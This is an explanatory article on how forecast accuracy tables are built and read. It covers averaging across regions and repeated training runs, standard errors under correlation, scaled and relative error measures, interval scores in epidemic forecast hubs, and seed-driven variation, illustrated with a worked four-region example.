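# Reporting forecast accuracy across many series and repeated training runs

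## What is averaged in a forecast results table

Forecasting models predict future values of quantities such as electricity demand, rainfall or the number of people with influenza. Researchers usually test a model on many regions, because a single region may be unusually easy or hard to predict. They then publish a table in which each row gives one model's average error, followed by a ± sign and a standard deviation. Each pair of numbers can summarize thousands of forecasts. To tell whether one model beats another, a reader therefore needs to know what the researchers averaged over and which kind of variation the standard deviation measures.

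### From single forecasts to one number

A series is one sequence of observations over time, here usually the record of one region. The forecast origin is the date at which a model makes a forecast, using only data up to that date, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead it forecasts. With monthly data, a forecast from March for May has March as its origin and a horizon of two. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways of choosing origins. With a fixed origin, the researcher forecasts once from the end of the training data, which gives one forecast per series at each horizon. With a rolling origin, the researcher moves the origin forward through the test period and forecasts again each time, so one unusual period affects the result less.

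A local model learns from a single region's series, so fifty regions need fifty models. A global model learns from all regions together, so one fitting produces every region's forecasts. Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024), in *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, fitted both kinds of regression to weekly influenza records from the 50 US states. Their one global model was the only regression that did worse, on average, than repeating the last observed value. Hewamalage and colleagues note, though, that global models are common practice among machine-learning researchers.

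A training run is one complete fitting of a model. Neural networks start from random weights and process the training data in random order, so two runs of the same model on the same data give slightly different forecasts. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, trained each of their models with five seeds. In their neural networks, the seed set the initial weights, the order of the training batches and which units were switched off at random during training (dropout). In XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, it set which part of the data each tree was fitted to.

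Running the same training twice with the same seed does not always give the same results. *SynForecast* (2026), a study of synthetic training data for forecasting, ran 20 of its test settings twice on graphics processors with identical seeds. Where the second pass included training, the results matched to the last bit in the 16 settings without hourly data and differed in all four hourly settings. The largest difference was about half the standard deviation between replicates. It is therefore safer to count runs and treat the seed as a run's label.

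A test of several models produces an array of errors with five dimensions: model, region, origin, horizon and run. Each cell holds the error of one model in one region, from one origin, at one horizon, in one run. To get one number per model, the researcher averages over the other four dimensions, or over three if the table has a separate column for each horizon.

Ahnaf and Sarkar forecast a drought index for the eight administrative divisions of Bangladesh over 72 test months. At a horizon of one month, five models and five runs give 5 × 8 × 72 × 5 = 14,400 errors for each version of the index. For the version that covers three months of weather, the results table lists their best model, a hybrid neural network, at 0.627 ± 0.009. They computed a root mean squared error over the 576 division-months of each run, then took the average and standard deviation of the five results. The ±0.009 therefore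 measures only variation between runs, because the first step had already combined the errors from different divisions and months. Their baseline, the persistence forecast, repeats the latest observed value and involves no random choice, so it has no spread across runs.

The number after the ± sign depends on the order of averaging. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a neural network for forecasting, reports two such numbers. One is the standard deviation across runs, after averaging each run over all origins. The other is the standard deviation across origins, after averaging each origin over all runs, and it measures how much the difficulty of forecasting changes from date to date. Thivierge and colleagues also averaged their errors in two ways. Averaging over weeks for each state showed where a model did well, and averaging over states for each week showed when it did well.

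### An example with four regions

In an invented example, two global models, A and B, and a simple baseline forecast four regions of very different size. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between forecast and observation. Each figure is already an average over origins and horizons.

| Region | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 80 | 90 |
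| South | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| East | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| West | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A model's relative error in a region is its error there divided by the baseline's, so lower is better and 1 means the two errors are equal. Model A has a relative error of 0.80 in the North and 0.90 in each of the other three regions. Model B has 0.90 in the North and 0.80 in each of the other three. Which model is better overall depends on how one averages the regions.

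Now suppose that a researcher trains each model five times. The relative error shifts by −0.010, −0.005, 0, +0.005 and +0.010 over the five runs, and each run's shift is the same for both models in every region. Model A's relative error in the North is then 0.790, 0.795, 0.800, 0.805 and 0.810, which corresponds to mean absolute errors from 79 to 81. In the West, its mean absolute error ranges only from 4.45 to 4.55. Real runs would vary less regularly, but a shared shift is a plausible simplification for a global model, since one set of fitted weights produces all the forecasts.

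### Three questions about a gap

A gap between two models in such a table can bear on three separate questions, and answering one convincingly may leave the others unanswered.

The narrowest question is whether these two sets of forecasts differ. It concerns two finished models, each from one particular run, and it matters to someone who has both and must pick one to use. The natural quantity is the loss differential, which is the error of one model minus that of the other for the same region, origin and horizon. *Error bars*, a machine learning course note from the University of Edinburgh, uses an example to show why one should compare case by case. If model A's loss were lower than B's by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases, A would clearly be better on such cases, even if the uncertainty of each model's own average were 0.5 and the two error bars overlapped almost completely.

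A developer who plans to retrain the model every month, or a researcher who recommends a method to others, also needs to know whether retraining would give the same ranking. One run per model cannot show this, however many forecasts the run contains. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares seven ways of setting data aside to tune global models, using three seeds. One approach gave the most accurate forecasts with two of the seeds, and another did with the third. With one of the seeds, these two approaches differed by 0.003 on one dataset and by 0.001 in the opposite direction on another. The broader finding, that holding out whole series generally beats the usual split by time, still held.

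More training runs cannot show whether the ranking of methods would hold in other regions or later periods, because every run is tested on the same regions and months. Thivierge and colleagues found that information about other states consistently improved influenza forecasts in some states, such as Idaho, and consistently worsened them in others, such as Nebraska. The gain also changed from season to season.

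Ahnaf and Sarkar's drought forecasts for Bangladesh show that a model's lead can look stable across training runs but be uncertain across test periods. They measured skill, which is one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the baseline's, so higher is better. Over five runs, their hybrid network scored 0.408 ± 0.016 and XGBoost scored 0.373 ± 0.006. The gap of 0.035 is more than twice the larger standard deviation, which looks like good evidence that retraining would preserve the order. But when they also resampled the test months, in blocks of twelve and with all eight divisions kept together, the plausible range for the gap was −0.030 to 0.090. XGBoost might well have come out ahead over another six years of weather. The ± values don't reflect this uncertainty because they only measure variation between training runs.

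### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their average. To estimate it from n values, one squares each value's distance from the average, adds the squares, divides by n − 1 and takes the square root. For model A in the North, the five squared distances add up to 0.00025. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation across runs of 0.0079.

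The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average. For n independent values with standard deviation s, it equals s/√n, so here it is 0.0079/√5, or about 0.0035. Collecting more data shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation about the same. In *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, Habibzadeh (2025) describes 36 people whose blood sugar averages 106 milligrams per decilitre with a standard deviation of 30, which gives a standard error of 30/√36 = 5. With 3,600 people, the standard deviation would still be around 30, since people would differ as much as before, but the standard error would fall to 0.5.

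A 95% confidence interval is usually the average plus or minus two standard errors, which gives 96 to 116 in the blood-sugar example. With few values, the multiplier has to be larger because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. For five values it is 2.78, so the 95% interval for Model A's average relative error in the North is 0.800 ± 0.010. This interval covers only the variation from retraining.

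According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, the "95%" in a 95% confidence interval is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over very many studies if every assumption held. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals and found misreadings in all groups, including statisticians and teachers of methodology. For forecast tables, the condition about assumptions matters most, because the formula s/√n assumes independent values and regions are seldom independent.

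### Averages of correlated values

Forecast errors in different regions tend to rise and fall together. A cold winter makes electricity demand forecasts less accurate across a whole country, and an early influenza season does the same to influenza forecasts in many states. The correlation ρ measures how closely two values move together, from 0 for unrelated values to 1 for values that move together exactly.

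Take n regional errors, each with variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), and let every pair have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has n terms of size s², one for each region, and n(n − 1) terms of size ρs², one for each ordered pair of regions. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With ρ = 0 this is s²/n, the square of the ordinary standard error. With ρ = 1 it is s², so averaging does not reduce the variance. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect, which Lynn and Gabler credit to a 1965 formula by Kish for cluster samples.

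The effective number of regions is the number of independent regions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 50 regions with ρ = 0.3, the bracket is 15.7 and the effective number is about 3.2. A researcher who treated the 50 regions as independent would report a standard error about four times too small. Adding regions would hardly raise the effective number, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) derives this limit for equally correlated measurements.

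| Regions | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The ceiling depends on the strong assumption that all pairs are equally correlated. Faes and colleagues also work out the case in which values stand in a row and their correlation fades with distance. At ρ = 0.5 between neighbours, 100 such values are equivalent to 34 independent ones, compared with 1.98 under equal correlation. Regions probably fall somewhere in between, since nearby regions share weather while a recession or a pandemic affects all of them. The equal-correlation formula is best used as a quick check on how much the number of regions may overstate the number of independent values.

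*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) applies the same formula to repeated training runs that share some choice, such as settings tuned only once. The shared choice makes the scores correlated, so past a certain point, adding runs no longer makes the average more precise.

In the four-region example, each run shifts all four relative errors by the same amount. The variation from retraining is therefore perfectly correlated between regions (ρ = 1), and the effective number of regions is one. The average over the regions has the same standard deviation across runs as a single region, 0.0079. If the shifts had been independent between regions, averaging would have halved it.

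Correlation helps, however, when one subtracts losses instead of averaging them. Two models that forecast the same region from the same origin tend to fail on the same difficult dates. If their losses have equal variance s² and correlation ρ, the variance of the loss differential is 2s²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, that is a tenth of the variance for uncorrelated losses.

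## Averaging errors across regions

In the four-region example, which model scores better depends on how much weight the average gives to the North, the only region where model A beats model B. The table shows the results of five common ways of averaging, all computed on the same forecasts. Lower is better in every row except the one that counts wins.

| Way of averaging | Model A | Model B | Better model |
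|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 27.9 | 29.5 | A |
| Arithmetic mean of relative errors | 0.875 | 0.825 | B |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.874 | 0.824 | B |
| Regions won against the other model | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | B |
| Total error divided by the baseline's total error | 0.826 | 0.874 | A |

### Raw errors

The simplest average is the sum of the four errors divided by four, which is 111.5/4 = 27.9 for A and 118/4 = 29.5 for B. A's error is 10 units lower than B's in the North, while B's is only 3.5 units lower across the other three regions combined. This average counts a unit of error the same wherever it occurs, which makes sense if a unit costs the same everywhere, as it roughly does for hospital beds. Hewamalage and colleagues accept this as a valid aim when the large series are the ones that matter, but they warn that a model can do well on all the smaller series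 and still rank lower because of the large ones. The result also depends on the units, so the average has no meaning if one country's sales are in yen and another's in euros.

With squared errors, a researcher must also choose whether to take the square root within each region and then average, or to average the squared errors over all regions and then take one root. If the figures in the example were root mean squared errors, averaging them directly would again give 27.9 for A and 29.5 for B. Averaging their squares and then taking the root would give 41.3 and 45.9, and the North would supply 94% of A's total instead of 72%. The choice can also change which model ranks first. A model with errors of 88, 10, 5 and 2.5 would beat A if the root were taken within each region (26.4 against 27.9) but lose to A if it were taken at the end (44.4 against 41.3). Two tables that both report a "root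 mean squared error" over many regions may therefore not be comparable. Ahnaf and Sarkar take one root over all eight divisions of Bangladesh, which does little harm because their drought index is standardized and has a similar range everywhere.

### Errors scaled by a region's history

To put large and small regions on the same footing, one can divide each region's error by a measure of how much that region usually varies. The best-known version is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler introduced in 2006. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, use this form:

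MASE = (1/N) Σ (MAEₙ / aₙ)

N is the number of regions and MAEₙ is the model's mean absolute error in region n over the test period. The scale aₙ is the average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| in that region's training data, where yₜ is the observation at time t and m is the length of the seasonal cycle (12 for monthly data). It is the average error of a forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier. If the West's monthly figures in the training data differed by 5 on average from those of the year before, A's error of 4.5 there becomes a scaled error of 4.5/5 = 0.9. The units cancel, and each region has equal weight in the average.

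The method breaks down when the training data vary little. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, note that influenza activity in the United States was very low in 2020–21. A scale computed from that season alone would be close to zero in many states, so dividing the next winter's errors by it would make them look very large. If the training data don't vary at all, the scale is zero and the score is undefined.

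A sudden change of level can make MASE misleading. Hewamalage and colleagues show a series whose level shifts at the forecast origin. The model's MASE is above 1, which would normally mean that it did worse than the seasonal baseline, but the baseline's error over the test period was larger than the model's. They also warn against setting m to 1 for long horizons, because the scale then reflects one-step forecasts while the model has to forecast many steps ahead. Shchur and colleagues point out that a change in a widely used data library can alter how software infers m, and with it every MASE in the table. A table that reports MASE should therefore give the value of m.

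The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) works the same way with squared errors. It divides each region's mean squared error by the mean squared change in that region's history, then takes the square root before averaging across regions. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer it for series that are mostly zeros, such as sales of a rarely bought item. A forecast of constant zero can have the lowest absolute error there, although it misses every sale.

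### Relative errors

A relative error takes its denominator from the test period, unlike a scaled error. If that period was unusually hard to forecast, the models and the baseline all have larger errors, so the ratio partly corrects for the difficulty. In the example, the four relative errors average 0.875 for A and 0.825 for B. B now leads because each region counts equally, and B beats A in three regions by the same margin by which it loses in the North.

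The denominator is again the weak point, this time because it depends on the baseline's luck. Suppose the baseline's error in the West had been 0.5 instead of 5 because last year's figures happened to repeat. The models' forecasts are unchanged, but their relative errors in the West become 9 for A and 8 for B. The means rise to 2.9 and 2.625, so both models now appear to have more than 2.5 times the baseline's error. The West accounts for 0.25 of the 0.275 gap between them.

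Averaging before dividing reduces this risk. Some measures divide each error by the baseline's error on the same date and then average the ratios. If the baseline is exactly right on even one date, the whole score is undefined. Dividing a region's mean absolute error by the baseline's mean absolute error, as in the example, gives an undefined score only if the baseline is exactly right on every date. With a single forecast per region, the two calculations are the same.

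### The geometric mean and the skill score

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For A it is (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9)^(1/4) = 0.874, and for B it is 0.824. These are nearly the same as the arithmetic means because the four ratios are close together. However, the two means behave differently when the baseline changes.

Suppose that another baseline has the same error in the North but four times the error elsewhere, with errors of 100, 80, 40 and 20. A's relative errors are then 0.8 in the North and 0.225 in each of the other regions, and B's are 0.9 and 0.2. The arithmetic mean is 0.369 for A and 0.375 for B, so A moves ahead although neither model has changed. The geometric mean is 0.309 for A and 0.291 for B, and B still leads by the same proportion as before.

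The choice of baseline does not affect how models rank by the geometric mean of their error ratios. Since ln(E/B) = ln E − ln B, where E is the model's error and B the baseline's, the log of the geometric mean is the average of ln E over regions minus the average of ln B. The second average is the same for every model, so a new baseline multiplies all the geometric means by the same factor. Reciprocal ratios also cancel. If a model has half the baseline's error in one of two regions and twice its error in the other, its geometric mean is 1, but its arithmetic mean is 1.25, which would rank it behind the baseline. The baseline would also score 1.25 against the model.

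Shchur and colleagues turn this into a skill score, for which higher is better:

S = 1 − exp[ (1/R) Σ ln clip(Eᵣ / Bᵣ) ]

Here R is the number of tasks, and Eᵣ and Bᵣ are the errors of the model and the baseline on task r. Clipping replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean of the clipped ratios, and subtracting it from 1 gives the typical share of the baseline's error that the model removes. With each region as a task, A's skill score is 0.126 and B's is 0.176. A task in fev-bench usually contains many series. The point-forecast score first takes an arithmetic mean of scaled errors within each task and then a geometric mean across tasks.

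The main defect of the geometric mean is that one tiny error can outweigh all the others. Without clipping, a model that forecast the West perfectly would have a ratio of 0 there, and so a geometric mean of 0 and a skill score of 1, however bad its other forecasts were. Clipping reduces this problem but does not remove it when there are few regions. A model that is perfect in the West and has twice the baseline's error in the other three regions gets a geometric mean of (2 × 2 × 2 × 0.01)^(1/4) = 0.53, or a skill score of 0.47, far above A and B. Across 100 tasks, one ratio at the lower limit instead of 1 reduces the geometric mean by only 4.5%.

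With clipping, the order of the models is independent of the baseline only while every ratio stays between 0.01 and 100. If a model's ratio falls below 0.01, clipping removes part of its advantage, and the amount depends on the baseline.

### Weights and wins

Equal weighting is a choice, and the ranking of A and B depends on it. If the North receives a weight w and the other three regions share the rest, A's mean relative error is 0.9 − 0.1w and B's is 0.8 + 0.1w, so A has the lower error only when w is above 0.5. Equal weighting gives the North 0.25, so B wins. Weighting by population, sales or electricity use would probably give the North more than half, and A would then win.

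If each region's relative error is weighted by that region's share of the baseline's total error, the baseline's errors cancel and the weighted mean equals the model's total error divided by the baseline's total error. This gives 111.5/135 = 0.826 for A and 118/135 = 0.874 for B, with the North receiving 100/135, or 74%, of the weight. Dividing one model's average error by another's therefore weights regions by size, even if the result looks like a scale-free score.

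Weights matter most when different models do well on different parts of the data. When Shchur and colleagues recomputed their ranking with equal total weight for each subject area, and then for each data frequency, it hardly changed. Their best model, Chronos-2, beat a randomly chosen rival on 91% of tasks under their main score, so almost any weighting would put it first.

A win rate depends only on which model has the lower error, not on the size of the difference. In fev-bench, it is the share of tasks on which a model has a lower error than another model, averaged over all the other models, with a tie counting as half a win. A near-zero denominator can't inflate it and an extreme region can't dominate it, but a narrow win counts as much as a large one. On Shchur and colleagues' point forecasts, a combination of classical statistical methods had a higher win rate than a neural network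 called TFT (47.7% against 45.7%) but a lower skill score (16.4% against 20.5%), so the statistical combination won slightly more often while TFT reduced the error by more.

A model's win rate also depends on which other models are compared. With only A, B and the baseline, A wins 5 of its 8 contests and B wins 7 of 8. Suppose the comparison also includes three more models, each with errors of 85, 19, 9.5 and 4.75. All three lose to A in every region but beat B in the North. A's win rate becomes 17 of 20 and B's becomes 16 of 20, so A overtakes B even though neither model's forecasts have changed. Mean ranks have the same weakness because they order the models in the same way as win rates.

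### Relative interval scores in epidemic forecast hubs

Forecast hubs, such as the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight for influenza, collect predictions of an epidemic from many teams and score them together. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022), by Cramer, Ray and colleagues, assesses the COVID-19 hub's death forecasts. The teams submit ranges as well as single numbers, so the hubs need a score that can handle both.

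*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes the weighted interval score (WIS). If a forecast of hospital admissions has a median of 80 and an 80% interval from 60 to 100, and 110 people are admitted, the interval's score is its width, 40, plus a penalty for the miss. The penalty is the distance of 10 multiplied by 2/0.2, where 0.2 is the probability that the interval leaves out, so the total is 140. The WIS multiplies this by a weight of 0.2/2 = 0.1, which gives 14, and adds half the median's absolute error of 30, which is 15. It then divides the sum by the number of intervals plus one half, here 1.5, which gives 19.3. The COVID-19 hub uses eleven intervals rather than one. The WIS is in the units of the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so the errors in the four-region example can stand in for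 interval scores.

Because the score is in the units of the data, it grows with the size of the epidemic. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, an evaluation of case forecasts, describes the WIS as highly correlated with the size of the counts. The hubs therefore also report a relative WIS. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, a study of forecasts based on wastewater, give the steps:

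1. For each pair of models i and j, divide the average WIS of i by the average WIS of j to get the ratio θᵢⱼ.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios to all M models, itself included: θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢₘ)^(1/M).
3. Divide θᵢ by the baseline's value θ_B.

The geometric mean in the relative WIS is taken over models, not locations, so it does not make all locations count equally. If every model forecasts every location on every date, and Wᵢ is the average WIS of model i, then θᵢⱼ = Wᵢ/Wⱼ, and θᵢ is Wᵢ divided by the geometric mean of all the models' averages. That divisor is the same for every model, so it cancels in the third step, and the relative WIS is Wᵢ/W_B, the ratio of two raw averages. In the example it is 0.826 for A and 0.874 for B, and the North has 74% of the weight.

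The pairwise step makes comparisons fairer when some forecasts are missing. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of combined COVID-19 forecasts, explains that models which happen to forecast mainly in quiet periods get lower average scores. The study therefore computes each pair's ratio only on the dates that both models forecast.

Suppose that B made no forecast for the North. Its average error over the other three regions would be 9.3, against 33.75 for the baseline over all four. The ratio of 0.28 is this low only because B had an easier task. On the three shared regions the ratio is 28/35 = 0.80. Comparing all pairs of models gives a relative score of 0.777 for B and 0.850 for A. B's score is far more sensible than 0.28, but it has still improved from 0.874 because B skipped the region where it was weak. A's score has worsened from 0.826, although its forecasts are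 unchanged. Pairwise comparison corrects for the difficulty of the missing forecasts only to the extent that they are equally difficult for all models.

In Mathis and colleagues' table for the 2022–23 influenza season, the plain averages are misleading for two models because they cover different sets of forecasts. UNC_IDD-InfluPaint submitted 76% of the possible forecasts, and its average WIS of 61.1 was better than the baseline's 67.7, but its relative WIS of 1.05 was worse than the baseline's. VTSanghani-ExogModel submitted 80%, and its average WIS of 72.3 was worse than the baseline's, but its relative WIS of 0.98 was better.

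When a model fails on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the baseline's error for that task. Under that rule, if B had no forecast for the North, its relative error there would be 1 and its skill score would fall from 0.176 to 0.154. Leaving out a region then improves a model's score only if the model would have done worse than the baseline there.

A hub can reduce the dominance of large states by taking logarithms of forecasts and observations before scoring. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a study of COVID-19 projections for England, shows why this works. The absolute error between the logarithms of a forecast f and an observation y is |ln(f/y)|, which is close to the percentage error when f and y are similar. A 10% miss therefore adds about the same amount to the score in a small state as in a large one. Zero has no logarithm, so a common solution is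 to add 1 to every forecast and observation.

The choice of scale can change whether a model appears better or worse than the baseline. In the 2022–23 season, the model JHU_IDD-CovidSP had a relative WIS of 1.88 on the original counts, nearly twice as bad as the baseline, and 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, clearly better than the baseline. We would expect this pattern from a model that was usually close in percentage terms but missed badly where counts were highest. For most of the other models, results on the two scales were much closer, and Mathis and colleagues found the same five leading models on both.

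Scores for single locations show variation that an average on either scale does not. Across individual states and territories, the relative WIS of the submitted models ranged from 0.32 to 12.35 in that season. The FluSight ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, stayed between 0.63 and 1, so it was at least as good as the baseline in every location.

### Scoring a total instead of its parts

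Some researchers add the regions together and score the national total, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that on one date each model's absolute errors equal its averages in the example. If A's forecast is too high in the North and too low in the other three regions, its national error is 80 − 18 − 9 − 4.5 = 48.5. If all four errors go in the same direction, it is 111.5. For B, the corresponding numbers are 62 and 118. Either model could have the smaller national error, and a table of absolute errors by region cannot show which because it omits the signs.

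Separate forecasts for a country and its regions generally do not add up, as Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020) note in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*. They call forecasts coherent when the regional numbers sum to the national number. To get coherent forecasts, a researcher can sum the regional forecasts, forecast the total and divide it up, or forecast every level and adjust the results until they add up. Researchers who report a score for a national total should state which method they used, since the same regional model can produce different national scores.

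Including the national total as another location works poorly for raw scores, because the nation is larger than any state and would dominate the average. Mathis and colleagues computed their main metrics over the fifty states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and analysed the national forecasts separately.

### How far the choice can move a ranking

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured the effect on real data from their employer, Field Nation, a US marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs. Each series is the monthly value of one customer's completed jobs, so customers take the place of regions. The data cover 67 months and 5,779 customers, of whom 1,887 had enough history to score. Islam and Mohammed compared the company's production method, which takes the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusts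 it for recent growth, with classical statistical methods, methods for irregular demand, global models, and large pretrained models. Every method forecast six months ahead from rolling origins.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series scored | 1 | 1,887 |
| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Rank of the production method | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |
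| Errors pooled in each test | 126 | 66,068 |

The two columns differ in methods and measures as well as in the level of scoring. Five of the six methods missing from the market total are global models, which need many series to train on. The total is scored by the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of observed values, and customers are scored by the mean RMSSE. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and the same 8 origins at both levels. The production method came 2nd on the total and 17th on customers, so the level of scoring explains most of its fall in rank.

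They also checked whether the result came from counting small customers as much as large ones. Weighting each customer by average monthly volume moved the production method only from 23rd to 20th of 25. In the four-region example, by contrast, size weights reverse the order. The method ranked 23rd in 1,992 of 2,000 new sets of customers drawn at random from the original ones. Extending the horizon to twelve months left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

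This is because customers' errors partly cancel in the market total. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Using last year's value with a growth adjustment works well for a smooth total but badly for a single customer, because any unusual month a year ago is carried into the forecast.

To see whether the change is gradual, Islam and Mohammed grouped the customers by size, added up the spending within each group and ranked 19 methods on the group totals. They repeated this with random groups.

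| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank by median WAPE | Rank by mean RMSSE | Rank by WAPE, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 16 |

When customers are grouped by size, most of the fall happens between one group and five. With random groups the fall is slower, because each group contains some large customers and remains fairly smooth. The first row also shows that a ranking based on one series and about two dozen overlapping forecasts can easily shift by a few places. On the market total, the production method came 5th by mean RMSSE here but 1st by RMSSE in the check with 8 origins.

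The reversal also appears in public data. Islam and Mohammed ran the same procedure on the M5 dataset, which contains sales of 30,490 item-store combinations at the US retailer Walmart. Of the seven simple methods they compared, the one built like the production method ranked first on the total and on the ten store totals but last on individual items, where the other six were all significantly better. After they added five pretrained models, it ranked 2nd of 12 on the total and still last on items.

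The Australian tourism data gave a weaker version of the same result. The 304 regional series are already smooth, so less cancels when they are added up. The method again fell from first to last, but only one of the six rivals was significantly better. This fits the cancellation explanation, although there are only three datasets. Islam and Mohammed also tried twice to find a statistic that would predict the size of the effect, and failed both times.

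The difference in significance is partly due to the number of errors in each test. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test for comparing two forecasts, divides the average loss differential by its standard error. If the errors were independent, going from 126 to 66,068 of them would shrink the standard error by a factor of √(66,068/126), or about 23. The same average differential, relative to the spread of the differentials, would then give a test statistic about 23 times as large. "No method is significantly better" on the total may therefore mean only that 126 errors are too few to detect a difference. Spending in the same month is not independent across customers, but the 19 significant results remained significant when the two researchers first averaged the differentials within each month.

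With so many errors, even the direction of a significant result can depend on the measure. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a better mean RMSSE than the production method (0.908 against 1.090), but the test on pooled absolute errors showed a significant difference in favor of the production method.

Islam and Mohammed also report a scaling mistake they made that others could repeat. The company has a rule that picks the three best methods for each customer from past performance and averages their forecasts. In a first analysis, this rule looked much worse than the production method alone. They had divided the rule's root mean squared error by the seasonal forecast's mean absolute error, but had used the seasonal forecast's root mean squared error for every other method. A mean absolute error is never larger than the corresponding root mean squared error, so the mistake inflated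 the rule's scores. With the correct denominator, the rule had a mean RMSSE of 0.724, against 0.946 for the production method.

The top of the customer ranking is less certain than the bottom. Two global neural networks, DeepAR (0.806) and N-HiTS (0.809), had the lowest mean RMSSE. The pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 led on the median, which ignores extreme customers, with 0.519 against 0.523 for DeepAR. Islam and Mohammed trained the two networks without a fixed seed, and when they repeated the whole benchmark, one network's score changed in the third decimal place. The mean scores of DeepAR and N-HiTS differ by only 0.003, so another repetition might reverse their order.

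## Repeating the training run and choosing what changes between runs

What changes between runs partly determines whether another repetition would reverse the order of DeepAR and N-HiTS. The standard deviation across runs covers only those changes, so the standard deviations in two tables may measure different kinds of variation even if both tables report five runs.

### What a seed controls

The seed can control the random numbers a model uses when it makes forecasts, as well as the starting weights, the data order and dropout. DeepAR, one of those two networks, predicts a distribution for the next step, draws a random value from it, feeds that value back in as if it were an observation, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. *C2FAR* (Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues, 2023) builds a forecasting network on the same design, generates 500 such paths for each forecast and uses the median as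 the point forecast.

If the values at some horizon follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the median of 500 draws has a standard error of about 1.25σ/√500, or 0.056σ. Drawing more paths reduces this noise without retraining. Repeating only the sampling from one trained model therefore gives a small spread, which does not measure the variation between training runs.

A new seed normally leaves the data split, the test period and the hyperparameters unchanged. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Researchers usually choose them by trying many combinations and comparing the errors on validation data, which are separate from the test data.

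Studies differ in which steps they repeat. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) tuned each model's settings once, then trained it with three seeds. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) repeated both tuning and training for each of three seeds, on the same data split.

In *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026), each of the five seeds also gives a new split into training, validation and test data. Some test sets are harder than others, so the errors of all models rise and fall together. The standard deviation across seeds can therefore be much larger than the gap between two models, even if one of them wins on every split. The paper's rule of thumb is that a lead of about one standard deviation is consistent across the splits. Readers can't check this from averages and standard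 deviations alone, because it depends on the difference between the models on each split.

Numerical precision can matter as much as the seed. Three training runs of *TinyCast* (2026), a model that forecasts new series without further training, differed by at most 0.0009 in point-forecast score. Repeating the calculation with more precise arithmetic changed the scores on two individual test settings by about 0.001.

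### Models without run-to-run noise

Like persistence, seasonal forecasts give the same numbers every time. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, note that the same holds for many classical local models. For example, ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own recent values and errors, repeats its forecasts exactly if its settings stay the same. Klee and Xia also list Chronos, a large pretrained forecasting model, as unaffected by the seed, both in its original form and after further training on their data.

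*What If TSF* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts that take written scenarios into account, runs systems that use scenarios three times. It runs pretrained numerical models only once if they return a single median forecast. When a provider's service has no reliable seed control, the three runs are separate calls with the same inputs.

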